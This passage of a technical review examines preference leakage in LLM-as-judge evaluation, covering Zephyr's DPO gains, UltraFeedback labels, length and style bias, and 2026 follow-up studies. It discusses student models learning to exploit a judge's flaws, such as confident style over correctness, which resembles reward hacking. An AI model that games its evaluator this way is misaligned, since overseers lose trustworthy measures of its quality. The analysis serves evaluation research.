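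The two family rows use the original students with different judges. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro, which belong to the same series as the writers, and 2.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, which are from older series. On AlpacaEval 2, with students this evenly matched, these scores correspond to an average lean of about 4 points per judge within a series and about 1 point across series.

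Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data. The drop also fits the familiarity account, since the writer's text is probably less predictable to an older relative. But the older models are also weaker judges, and inconsistent verdicts narrow the gap between two judges regardless of their biases. The 2.8% may therefore understate the leakage that a strong judge from another series would show. The test also had older models judge a newer model's text, the reverse of Zephyr's recipe.

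### Training method, amount of text and size of student

The average preference leakage score depended heavily on how the student learned. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on text written by the judge, 5.2% after DPO, and −2.7% when, without further training, the student's prompt included four answers written by the judge. The DPO students started from a model trained on human-written answers, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose the better of two answers to each prompt.

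Li and colleagues suggest that DPO's focus on preferences limits the transfer of the judge's biases. There may be a simpler reason. GPT-4o and Gemini must have agreed on many of the pairs, and where they agreed, their students received the same training. Students that learned mostly the same thing will write similar answers, so the two judges' verdicts will differ little. The low score would then reflect the similarity between the two sets of labels, and both sets could still carry their labelers' biases.

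For supervised fine-tuning, the score rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data. Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human-written answers, or with UltraFeedback's answers from many models, so that the judge's text made up 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. They found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Diluting the judge's text therefore reduces leakage in proportion, but a small share may still have some effect.

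Li and colleagues tested 13 base models from three lines and found that smaller students generally had higher leakage scores. In the Qwen 3 line, for example, the average fell from 31.8% at 0.6B to 25.6% at 14B. An earlier comparison had suggested that larger students absorb more of the writer's habits, because 14B Qwen students scored higher than 7B Mistral students, but those two lines also differ in pretraining. All 13 models scored between 23% and 36%, so size had less influence than the writer or the training method.

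This result doesn't fit well with the idea that leakage grows as imitation improves, because a larger model should imitate better. Perhaps small students easily copy a writer's layout and phrasing but not its reasoning. Their answers would then differ mainly in presentation, so the judge's stylistic preferences would decide more of the comparisons.

### Which questions show the most leakage

Mathematics questions had the lowest leakage score, at 7.7%. Business, everyday life and science were all around 17%, writing was at 21.0%, and programming was highest, at 31.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is stronger on subjective questions, and they count programming among these because a task can have more than one good solution.

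The figure for programming is still surprising, since people can check code by running it. The judges on these benchmarks only read the code. They may have relied on comments, structure and the accompanying explanation, all of which a student can copy from its writer without learning to write working code.

The judges' reasons were much less informative. When Li and colleagues sorted them by the quality they mentioned, the scores ranged only from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness, with factual accuracy at 29.2%. A judge that cites accuracy is therefore no less likely to be favoring its student than one that cites creativity.

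### What the student carries over

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. That explanation fits poorly when judges favor their students, the models trained on their data. Li and colleagues showed judges an answer and asked whether one of their students had written it. GPT-4o was right 60.0% of the time, Llama 54.2% and Gemini 25.4%, while guessing would give about 50%. Gemini favored its own student most strongly but was the worst at recognizing it.

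The students' answers did contain identifiable traces. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 80% of the answers from three students and tested it on the rest. It identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This isn't an even comparison with the judges, because BERT had thousands of labeled examples and they had none. But the result does show that the writers left consistent marks on their students, and a judge can respond to such marks without being able to tell where they came from.

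*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measured how much closer training brings a student to the model that wrote its training data. A small Llama model was shown two answers, one by a large Qwen model and one by a smaller Qwen student, and had to pick the larger model's. Counting only cases where it chose the same answer in both orders, it was right 65.8% of the time before the student trained on the larger model's answers and 58.1% afterwards. The student had become harder to tell apart from the larger model, though some difference remained. Because both were Qwen models, a student from another developer would probably differ more from the larger model before training.

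Style accounts for a good part of what the judges respond to. When Li and colleagues rewrote the style of the answers for one pair of students and had the judges compare them again, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting removes the habits that each student learned from its writer, but it also makes the two sets of answers more alike, which gives judges less to disagree about. Either effect could have lowered the score. The remaining 9.0% could come from features that rewriting leaves in place, such as the choice and order of points, or from real differences in content that GPT-4o and Gemini value differently. Among the remedies Li and colleagues tried, calibrating the judge's verdicts worked better than paraphrasing.

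### Evidence from a public leaderboard

The experiments show that leakage can happen when researchers set up the conditions for it. To find out whether it affects published rankings, Li and colleagues compared how 41 models ranked on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, and on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. A student that gains from leakage should rank higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on LMArena.

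The evidence about models trained on text from OpenAI's models comes from three of the 41 models, the 7B, 13B and 33B versions of Vicuna. All three were trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, so they are closer to one observation than three. A difference in rank could also come from the prompts, which differ between the two sites, or from GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. The 41 include others trained on such text, such as Tülu 2 and WizardLM-13B, and a check that covered all the models trained this way would be more convincing.

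### Later tests

Some later work assumes the finding is correct. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites it as a reason not to treat a judge's approval of a related model as independent confirmation. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing the finding, and neither found clear leakage.

Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the test tasks, step-by-step procedures for 40 reasoning skills, and the 353 worked solutions used to train three small Qwen models. Opus also judged the models' answers. Because of this overlap, Strozzi had GPT-5.4 judge the same answers. The two judges agreed on at least 93% of the verdicts for every model.

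The choice of judge made little difference to the measured gain for the smallest student, which has 0.8 billion parameters. When the student had the relevant procedure in its prompt, Opus passed 59.0% of its answers before training and 70.5% after. GPT-5.4 passed 58.5% and 70.0%, so the gain was 11.5 points under both judges. Without the procedure, the gain was 4.5 points under Opus and 3.0 under GPT-5.4, a difference of three tasks out of 200.

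This result is useful because it compares the student before and after it learned from Opus, which removes any general difference in strictness between the judges. But 83.5% of the tasks called for a yes or no, a single word or a ranking. Such answers leave little room for taste, and Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on mathematics. Strozzi's result suggests that circularity does limited harm when answers are easy to check, but it is much weaker evidence about open-ended chat.

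*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, from October 2026, includes a test for preference leakage on open-ended answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students, and the researchers trained a Granite model and a Qwen model on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the trained models' feedback on 200 new scenarios for seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. The researchers reasoned that if Sonnet 5.5 favored models trained on Sonnet 5's text, its scores for both the Granite and Qwen models should rise relative to GPT's as the amount of that text grew.

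On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Of the 14 combinations of student and quality, three changed significantly in the predicted direction, six changed significantly in the opposite direction, and five showed no clear change. No quality changed as predicted for both students. The researchers concluded that the evidence doesn't support a bias toward the source of the training data.

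The design could easily have missed preference leakage, though. It varied the amount of Claude's text, but Claude's share was 100% in every condition. If a thousand examples are enough to teach a student Claude's style, the leakage was already present in the smallest condition, and more examples would have added little. Both judges also saw Claude's feedback as a reference when they scored correctness and completeness. GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore have rewarded resemblance to Claude's text too, which would hide any extra reward from Claude. In the larger Qwen conditions, some answers trailed off into repeated or unrelated text, and the two judges treated these answers differently.

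A stronger test would keep the two judges and train a second copy of each student model on feedback written by a GPT model. If judges favor models trained on a relative's text, Claude's scores should exceed GPT's by more for the students trained on Claude's text than for the copies trained on GPT's. Comparing the two gaps would cancel out a difference in strictness between the judges.

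## Training on the judge's own labels

GPT-4 can shape a student model without writing any of its training text, by marking which of two answers is better. In Zephyr and several similar recipes, it labeled answers this way and also judged the benchmark. Li and colleagues found a lower leakage score after DPO, but the score misses any preferences that two labelers share, so it doesn't establish how much of a labeler's preferences a student learns.

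### Learning a standard and exploiting a flaw

A student model trained on GPT-4's verdicts shifts toward whatever GPT-4 rates highly, whether that is covering the whole question or using a tidy, confident tone that hides false statements. Either change then raises its score on a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge.

The two kinds of gain are easier to separate if a judge's score J is the answer's real quality Q plus the judge's error E. The change during training is then

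$$\Delta J = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

The student has learned a good standard to the extent that Q rises, and has exploited a flaw to the extent that E rises. When the same model labels and judges, the benchmark measures only the sum, ΔQ + ΔE. A second judge has its own error E′ and measures ΔQ + ΔE′. If the gain disappears under the second judge, it probably came from a flaw peculiar to the first. If the gain survives, either the answers improved or both judges make the same mistake of favoring some style or length. Judges from several model families, and often people, share such preferences.

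Length shows how hard the separation can be. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that DPO on UltraFeedback made answers 40 to 45% longer than they were after SFT, while scores improved on every test. The added length may be a mix of useful detail and padding that GPT-4 rates highly. The paper also attributes part of the lengthening to DPO's formula, which would make that part a side effect of the method, not the labels. In AlpacaFarm, answers grew longer after preference training whether people or models had supplied the labels.

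A model's scores from its labeler can keep rising after its other scores have started to fall. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers trained a 13B Tülu 2 model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's UltraFeedback ratings. Over three passes through the prompts, the model kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge. Its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, peaked after one pass. Its score on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions such as writing more than 400 words, peaked after half a pass. Similarly, loosening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point lowered math scores, while the loosest setting gave the best AlpacaEval 2 result. According to the researchers, a model that follows GPT-4's preferences more closely will also win more often when GPT-4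 judges.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4's later verdicts were wrong, since a student model could become better at conversation and worse at arithmetic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In some of their runs, scores from the judge used in training rose while scores from a separate, stronger judge fell.

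An experiment in AlpacaFarm suggests that using the same model to label and judge can hide such a decline. When crowdworkers provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, pushing the student harder toward the reward model raised its win rate up to a point and then lowered it. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both jobs, the win rate never fell. Dubois and colleagues warn that this would lead developers to train for too long. They attribute the difference partly to consistency, because inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. On their measure of how much repeated judgments vary, people scored 0.35 and GPT-4 scored 0.1. The missing decline is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 favored its own students.

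Training on a judge's labels usually changes that judge's scores much more than it changes scores on tests that need no judge. Cui and colleagues found that preference training raised UltraLM-13B's average win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 16.8 points, but raised its average on nine benchmarks with answer keys by only one point. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) likewise reports that preference training had very small effects on everything it measured except the scores from model judges. Either the models mostly learned the judge's preferences from the labels, or they learned conversational skills that answer keys don't capture.

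### Whether labels make up for a weak writer

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared the value of a strong model's labels with that of its text. They took about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT prompts with GPT-3.5 answers and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. Their base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

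In the simpler runs, the student, a base model, went through SFT on one writer's answers to all the prompts. In the others, it went through SFT on 10% of the prompts and then DPO on the remaining 90%. SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on 10% of them. Each preference pair contained one answer by the writer and one by the student, and GPT-4 or Claude chose between them. The labeler then judged the trained student against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, using the same instructions as for labeling.

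| Writer | Labeler | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | GPT-4 | starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | over 10 points higher for most base models |
| GPT-4 | none | GPT-4 | as good as the row above, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | little or no better than GPT-4's text alone |

The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that labels mainly make up for a weak writer. GPT-4's labels make up some of the shortfall in GPT-3.5's answers, but a student that has already learned from GPT-4's answers has much less to gain from the labels. Studies that start from GPT-3.5's text may therefore overestimate what labels can do.

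The results also fit a less favorable explanation. SFT on GPT-4's answers teaches the student to write like GPT-4, and DPO on GPT-4's labels teaches it what GPT-4 likes. Both bring the student closer to the judge, so a student that has already had one kind of training gains little from the other. The paper's hypothesis, that labels help when there is a discrepancy between the SFT text and the evaluator, covers both explanations. The paper then equates this discrepancy with a weaker writer.

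The experiments can't distinguish between the two because the labeler is also the judge in every run. Sharma and colleagues chose this design to keep a mismatch between the labels and the test from distorting the results, and they kept it in the version later published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It would have been informative to have GPT-4 judge the students trained on Claude's labels and Claude judge those trained on GPT-4's, and this would have required little or no new training. If GPT-4's labels taught a generally better standard, the students trained on them should also gain about 10 points when Claude is the judge.

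Other evidence suggests that closeness to the judge is only part of the explanation. In the NeurIPS version, Mistral gains 14.4 points from GPT-4's labels and about 20 from SFT on GPT-4's text. Li and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4o favors a student trained on its text by about 5 points, far less than 20, although they tested different models against different rivals. Crowdworkers also preferred LLaMA-GPT4 to Alpaca, which is further evidence that a model learns something people value from GPT-4's text.

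Sharing a labeler and judge didn't guarantee a higher score either. GPT-4's labels helped Llama 7B much less than the other base models. To test whether Llama's preference pairs were the cause, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral on each other's pairs. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the swap made no clear difference, and the base model mattered far more. The training method also mattered. PPO with the same GPT-4 labels added at most 3.4 points to Mistral's score, which the researchers think may reflect their limited computing budget.

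They also use a simulation to explain why imitation can beat labels. A weak student chooses among 100 actions, mostly around the 40th percentile of quality, while a strong teacher's choices center on the 80th. Training on labeled pairs of the student's own actions improves the student, but copying the teacher works better, because the pairs contain almost no actions as good as the teacher's choices. The simulation doesn't match the real experiments closely, since every pair in those experiments included an answer by the writer.

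That way of building pairs makes the last row of the table harder to interpret. When GPT-4 was both writer and labeler, it compared its own answer with one from a much smaller model, and presumably chose its own nearly every time. DPO on such pairs largely trains the model to imitate GPT-4's text again. The row shows that this second round of imitation adds little, but it is weaker evidence about labels on answers of similar quality.

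### One student, three judges

Cui and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison when they had people, Claude-3 Sonnet and GPT-4 all grade UltraLM-13B-PPO. For this model, the labeler and the judge overlapped only partly, because GPT-4 had labeled 45% of the 749,702 preference pairs used to train its reward model.

The researchers compared UltraLM-13B-PPO with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and with GPT-3.5-turbo on UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, a collection of deliberately complicated instructions. Three university students judged 100 pairs of answers from each set. The researchers dropped the pairs on which all three gave different verdicts, which left 266 pairs but removed the most contested cases. The table shows how often each judge preferred UltraLM-13B-PPO.

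| Test set | People | GPT-4, same pairs | GPT-4 minus people | GPT-4, full set | Claude-3, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.5% | 83.9% | 5.4 points | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 68.1% | 57.1% | −11.0 points | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| UltraChat | 46.3% | 61.0% | 14.7 points | 64.9% | 73.5% |
| Average | 64.3% | 67.3% | 3.0 points | 69.7% | 76.1% |

According to the paper, Claude-3 judged the same 266 pairs, but its percentages don't fit that number. People judged 91 Evol-Instruct pairs, and no whole number of wins out of 91 gives 59.6%. The full set has 218 pairs, and 130 wins out of 218 does give 59.6%. Claude-3's figures should therefore be compared with GPT-4's on the full sets.

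The average difference of 3 points between GPT-4 and people hides two large differences in opposite directions. To see whether chance could explain them, take the standard error of the difference between two win rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n pairs:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For UltraChat's 82 pairs, this gives a standard error of 7.7 points, or a 95% margin of about 15 points either way. For Evol-Instruct, the margin is about 14 points. These margins are somewhat too wide because the formula treats the verdicts as independent, although GPT-4 and the students judged the same pairs. Allowing for their typical rate of agreement reduces both margins to about 12 points. The UltraChat difference is then probably real, and the Evol-Instruct difference is borderline. The contrast between the two sets is more certain, at 25.7 points with a margin of about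 21 even under the wider estimate.

The margin of error for the average is 7 or 8 points, so the test can't rule out that GPT-4 was as much as 10 points too generous overall, or several points too strict.

GPT-4's disagreement with people depends on the kind of question. On reasoning tasks, it gave UltraLM-13B-PPO more losses and fewer ties than the students did. Cui and colleagues had another expert work out the correct answers, and the result was close to the students' verdicts, with 42% wins, 26% ties and 32% losses. GPT-4's mistakes on these tasks hurt a model trained partly on its own labels instead of favoring it.

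The higher win rates from Claude-3 remain the best evidence against a bias peculiar to GPT-4. On the full sets, GPT-4's average was 6.4 points lower, but Claude-3 seldom declared ties, and counting each tie as half a win reduces the gap to about 3.5 points. Favoritism toward the OpenAI rivals could explain that remaining gap.

On UltraChat, GPT-4 favored the student's answers much more than people did, and Claude-3 favored them even more. Shared taste therefore remains a serious possibility, because both models may have rewarded something in the answers that people cared about less. The same comparison for UltraLM-13B before PPO would show whether preference training widened this gap, but only GPT-4's verdicts are available for that version.

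### Changing the labeler

GPT-4's labels can be compared with human choices without a benchmark judge. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets of human preferences. On average, it picked the answer that people had preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so GPT-4's labels must contain a standard that people partly share. Adding human-labeled data to its training raised the average to 71.0%. However, the added data made almost no difference on WebGPT, the only one of the four datasets that neither version was trained on. Accuracy there was 65.1% without the human data and 65.2% with it.

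GPT-4 also agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with each other. On 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, it gave the same verdict as a given annotator 59.7% of the time on average. The three pairs of annotators agreed 54.7%, 55.4% and 58.1% of the time. Since ties were allowed, guessing would give 33%. With agreement this low, GPT-4 and people could still differ systematically, as they did on UltraChat.

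AlpacaFarm's human evaluation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain people recognize. Crowdworkers credited GPT-4's labels with a gain of 6 points, with a margin of about 5, so the gain is probably real but could be small. Human labels added a further 5 points, but some of that may come from the same kind of overlap, because crowdworkers supplied both those labels and the final verdicts.

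If a high score from GPT-4 depended on training with GPT-4's labels, models trained on human labels should score much worse when GPT-4 judges. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the results of training the same Tülu 2 model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The table shows the average instruction-following score across two versions of AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 models judge, and IFEval, which they don't.

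| Preference data | Labeler | Pairs | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | none | 0 | 44.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | people | 9,686 | 44.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 46.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | people | 20,465 | 50.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of four ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 52.8 |

Votes from Chatbot Arena's users did nearly as well as UltraFeedback with a third as many pairs, but the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. The AlpacaFarm set with GPT-4's labels did 1.8 points better than the other AlpacaFarm set, but it is also twice as large. A student can therefore improve on tests judged mostly by GPT-4 without training on any of GPT-4's labels. This would be expected if GPT-4 judges by a good standard or if it shares people's tastes.

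*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a closer comparison, in which several models labeled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers and a student was trained on each set of labels. Labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B led to similar results across the benchmarks, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. Meta's model could evidently replace OpenAI's at this stage with little loss. The comparison is weaker evidence about bias in the judge, because an average over many benchmarks can hide a small shift on the few that use a judge.

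*Unpacking DPO and PPO* split UltraFeedback into three groups by the strength of the answering models, and only the strongest group contained text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. If GPT-4 rewarded students for learning from its family's answers at this stage, training on that group should have produced the best instruction-following score. It produced 47.6, compared with 48.2 for the middle group and 46.2 for the weakest, which included Alpaca and Pythia-12B. The full dataset produced 52.8. Each group had far fewer prompts than the full dataset, and its answers were closer in quality, so the student may have learned less from GPT-4's choices.

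## How much of Zephyr's gain came from matching the judge

Zephyr's gain could mean its improvement over its own SFT model or its standing against Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on human preferences. Zephyr improved on its SFT model from 6.64 to 7.34 on MT-Bench and from 85.65% to 90.60% on AlpacaEval. It led Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench, 7.34 to 6.86, but trailed it on AlpacaEval, 90.60% to 92.66%. Tunstall and colleagues mention only the MT-Bench lead in their abstract.

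Circularity could help Zephyr more in the comparison with Llama-2-Chat than in the one with its own SFT version. Zephyr and its SFT version both learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's dialogues, so any bias in GPT-4's scores toward such text raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. The remaining difference comes from the DPO stage, where GPT-4 supplied the labels and OpenAI's models supplied some of the answers. Llama-2-Chat learned from neither dataset, so the dialogues, labels and answers could all help Zephyr against it.

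### How certain the gain is

The ablations in Zephyr's paper show what each training step added. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76% | 1.63 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% | 1.23 |
| SFT, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.54% | 1.44 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% | 1.22 |
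| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.60% | 1.03 |

After one epoch of DPO, the AlpacaEval gain was 0.42 points. Its standard error is √(1.23² + 1.22²), or about 1.7 points, so the gain is well within noise. The released model gained 4.95 points with a standard error of 1.6, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 8.1 points. This interval is probably somewhat too wide, because both models answered the same prompts.

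Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain therefore came in the second and third epochs. By then the model already ranked the responses in the training pairs as GPT-4 had, and Tunstall and colleagues describe it as strongly overfitted. The later epochs pushed the model further in the direction the existing labels had set, without adding new judgments about quality.

The MT-Bench scores have no published standard errors. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the mean of 160 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.2, and a difference of 0.36 after one epoch could easily be chance. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly and suggested that small differences on it may be random. The released model also had the highest MT-Bench score of several combinations of epochs that Zephyr's developers tested, and the highest of several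 noisy scores tends to include some luck. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored the released model again in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and got 7.02.

Other groups have repeated the recipe and also found gains. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback for one epoch. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.3 to 7.3 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 4.8 to 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. In a separate run by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, that win rate rose from 4.7% to 14.7%. DPO on GPT-4's labels does raise GPT-4's ratings, though the size of the gain varies between runs.

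### The argument that the gain is an artifact

The case against Zephyr's gain has four premises:

1. GPT-4 labeled the preference pairs and judged the benchmarks.
2. GPT-4 gives text like its own family's more credit than its quality warrants.
3. DPO moved Zephyr's answers toward such text.
4. That move raised the score, and better answers did not.

GPT-4's double role is documented, but the evidence for its favoritism is weaker. Judges from four open model families raised the scores of their own family's answers by 6.7 points. However, Li and colleagues found a leakage score of only 2.8% when the judges came from older series than the models that wrote the training data.

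Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge AlpacaEval answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. GPT-3.5-turbo won 19.3% of comparisons under GPT-4 Turbo, 16.7% under Claude and 28.9% under Mistral. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 30.2%, 20.5% and 34.3%, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo thus gave these two models from its own family higher win rates than Claude did, but lower ones than Mistral did. The test could understate family preference, because the models were compared against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers.

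### What DPO changed in the answers

Length is the best-measured feature. In Meng and colleagues' run, the average answer grew by 62% on AlpacaEval 2, from 914 to 1,477 on the benchmark's length scale, and by about 20% on Arena-Hard. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports increases of 10% to 40% across several models.

These figures don't quite fit the idea that DPO taught the student to write like GPT-4. On the same AlpacaEval scale, GPT-4's March 2023 version averages 1,371 and its June version 1,140. The student's answers were shorter than both before DPO and longer than both after it, though still well short of GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049. Simply imitating GPT-4 would not have made the answers longer than GPT-4's, but learning that longer answers tend to win could well have.

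The evidence on tone and format consists only of examples. Zephyr's paper shows the model's answers to a user who asks it to "roast" them. After SFT alone, it insults the user's taste in music and burnt chicken. After DPO, it offers "constructive criticism" under headings such as "Communication skills" and "Time management". In an example from Meng and colleagues, the DPO model answers a question about spotting genuine interest in a conversation. Its answer begins "As an AI" and goes on to list six labeled points. Both DPO answers are polite and itemized, like ChatGPT's, and the first follows the user's request less well than the SFT version did. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, and Tunstall and colleagues did not measure how closely Zephyr's wording resembled GPT-4's before or after DPO.

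One of their ablations tells against simple copying. They gave the SFT model another epoch of SFT, this time on the answers GPT-4 had ranked highest in UltraFeedback. If resembling those answers were enough to please GPT-4, the scores should have gone up. MT-Bench instead fell from 6.64 to 6.19 and AlpacaEval from 85.65% to 78.54%, a drop of almost four standard errors. (The paper's text says that this step made no impact, but its own results show the decline.)

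DPO raised the scores using the same top-ranked answers, but it also used the rejected answer in each pair, so Zephyr's gain must have come from the contrast between the two. This weakens the claim that the student's writing moved toward GPT-4's, as does the fact that GPT-4 wrote only a minority of the top-ranked answers. The student may still have moved toward the kind of answer GPT-4 prefers.

Training on the labels also required a model that was already competent. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, it scored 4.76 on MT-Bench. The model had not learned the conversation format and kept printing the markers that open a new turn.

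### How much weight judges give to style

Learning the judges' preferences matters little for a student model if judges score mainly on content. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested whether they do on Arena-Hard, mostly with fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. The judge gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities. The researchers calculated how closely each quality's scores tracked the overall scores across models, and averaged the result over four judges: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

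| Quality | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.999 is probably too high to reflect style alone. The judge gave all its verdicts together, so it may have picked a winner first and then rated that answer's style higher. Correctness also correlates fairly well with the overall score, perhaps because better models tend to be better at everything.

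A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers altered all of their top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Adding an important error to every answer lowered the model's score far less than shortening the answers did. The researchers introduced the errors by hand, for example by changing a condition that always holds to one that never does. They made the other changes with GPT-4o-mini, which they instructed to keep all factual claims. Shortening the answers may still have removed explanations that a reader would want, so part of the 63% could be deserved. The judge may also have failed to detect many of the errors, rather than detecting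 them and giving them little weight. A student model in training gets the same incentive in either case, because the judge rates a fuller answer in the right tone above a correct one.

This supports the view that a judge's taste in style can raise a score without better content. It is better evidence that judges share a taste than that they favor their own model family, because style predicted the overall score almost perfectly for all four judges, including Claude.

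### How much of the gain is length

The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 offers a way to remove one part of this taste. In its logistic regression, the probability that model m beats the rival b on prompt x is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms represent the two models' general strength. γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ terms let difficulty matter more for some models than others. Δℓ, the model's answer length minus the rival's, is divided by its standard deviation. The function tanh flattens out at large values, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge for this pair of models. The corrected win rate is the average of q with the length term removed.

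In the two repetitions of Zephyr's recipe, the corrected win rates also rose after DPO.

| Run | Win rate, SFT | Win rate, DPO | Corrected, SFT | Corrected, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 6.2% | 12.5% | 8.4% | 15.1% |
| Zheng, Wang and colleagues | 4.7% | 14.7% | 8.7% | 17.3% |

In percentage points, the correction hardly matters. The gain goes from 6.3 to 6.7 points in one run and from 10.0 to 8.6 in the other. But a point means more near zero than it does near 50%, and the regression works in log-odds, so that is the fairer scale. The log-odds of a win rate p are

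$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In Meng and colleagues' run, correcting for length reduces the gain from logit(0.125) − logit(0.062) = 0.77 to 0.66, or by 14%. In the other run, the gain falls from 1.25 to 0.79, or by 37%. On this measure, length accounts for between 14% and 37% of what DPO added.

That range is rough, partly because the length correction can fail. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. Zephyr's recipe is a likely problem case. An SFT model whose answers average less than half the length of GPT-4 Turbo's will seldom write one as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so the regression has to be extrapolated to estimate how the judge would treat answers of similar length.

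Experiments that limit length during training support the same conclusion. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a test with Phi-2, a small model, on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the model's MT-Bench score from 5.92 to 6.48 and its average answer length from 252 to 276. With a length penalty, the score was 6.50 and the length 269. This is a mild test, because the penalty removed only about 30% of the added length. The method proposed in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* shortened answers more, by 8% to 38% compared with ordinary DPO, and they scored higher on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

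Most of the gain thus remains when length doesn't grow as much. AlpacaEval's corrected figure adjusts only for length, not for other aspects of style such as lists, headings and a confident tone. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include these features.

### How people ranked Zephyr

People never got to compare Zephyr with its SFT version in the tests its developers reported, so human votes bear only on the comparison with Llama-2-Chat-70B. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update by the group that runs the voting site, lists ratings from December 2023. Llama-2-Chat-70B had 1069 points from 8,659 votes, and Zephyr had 1045 from 8,412. The ratings predict how often model A beats model B:

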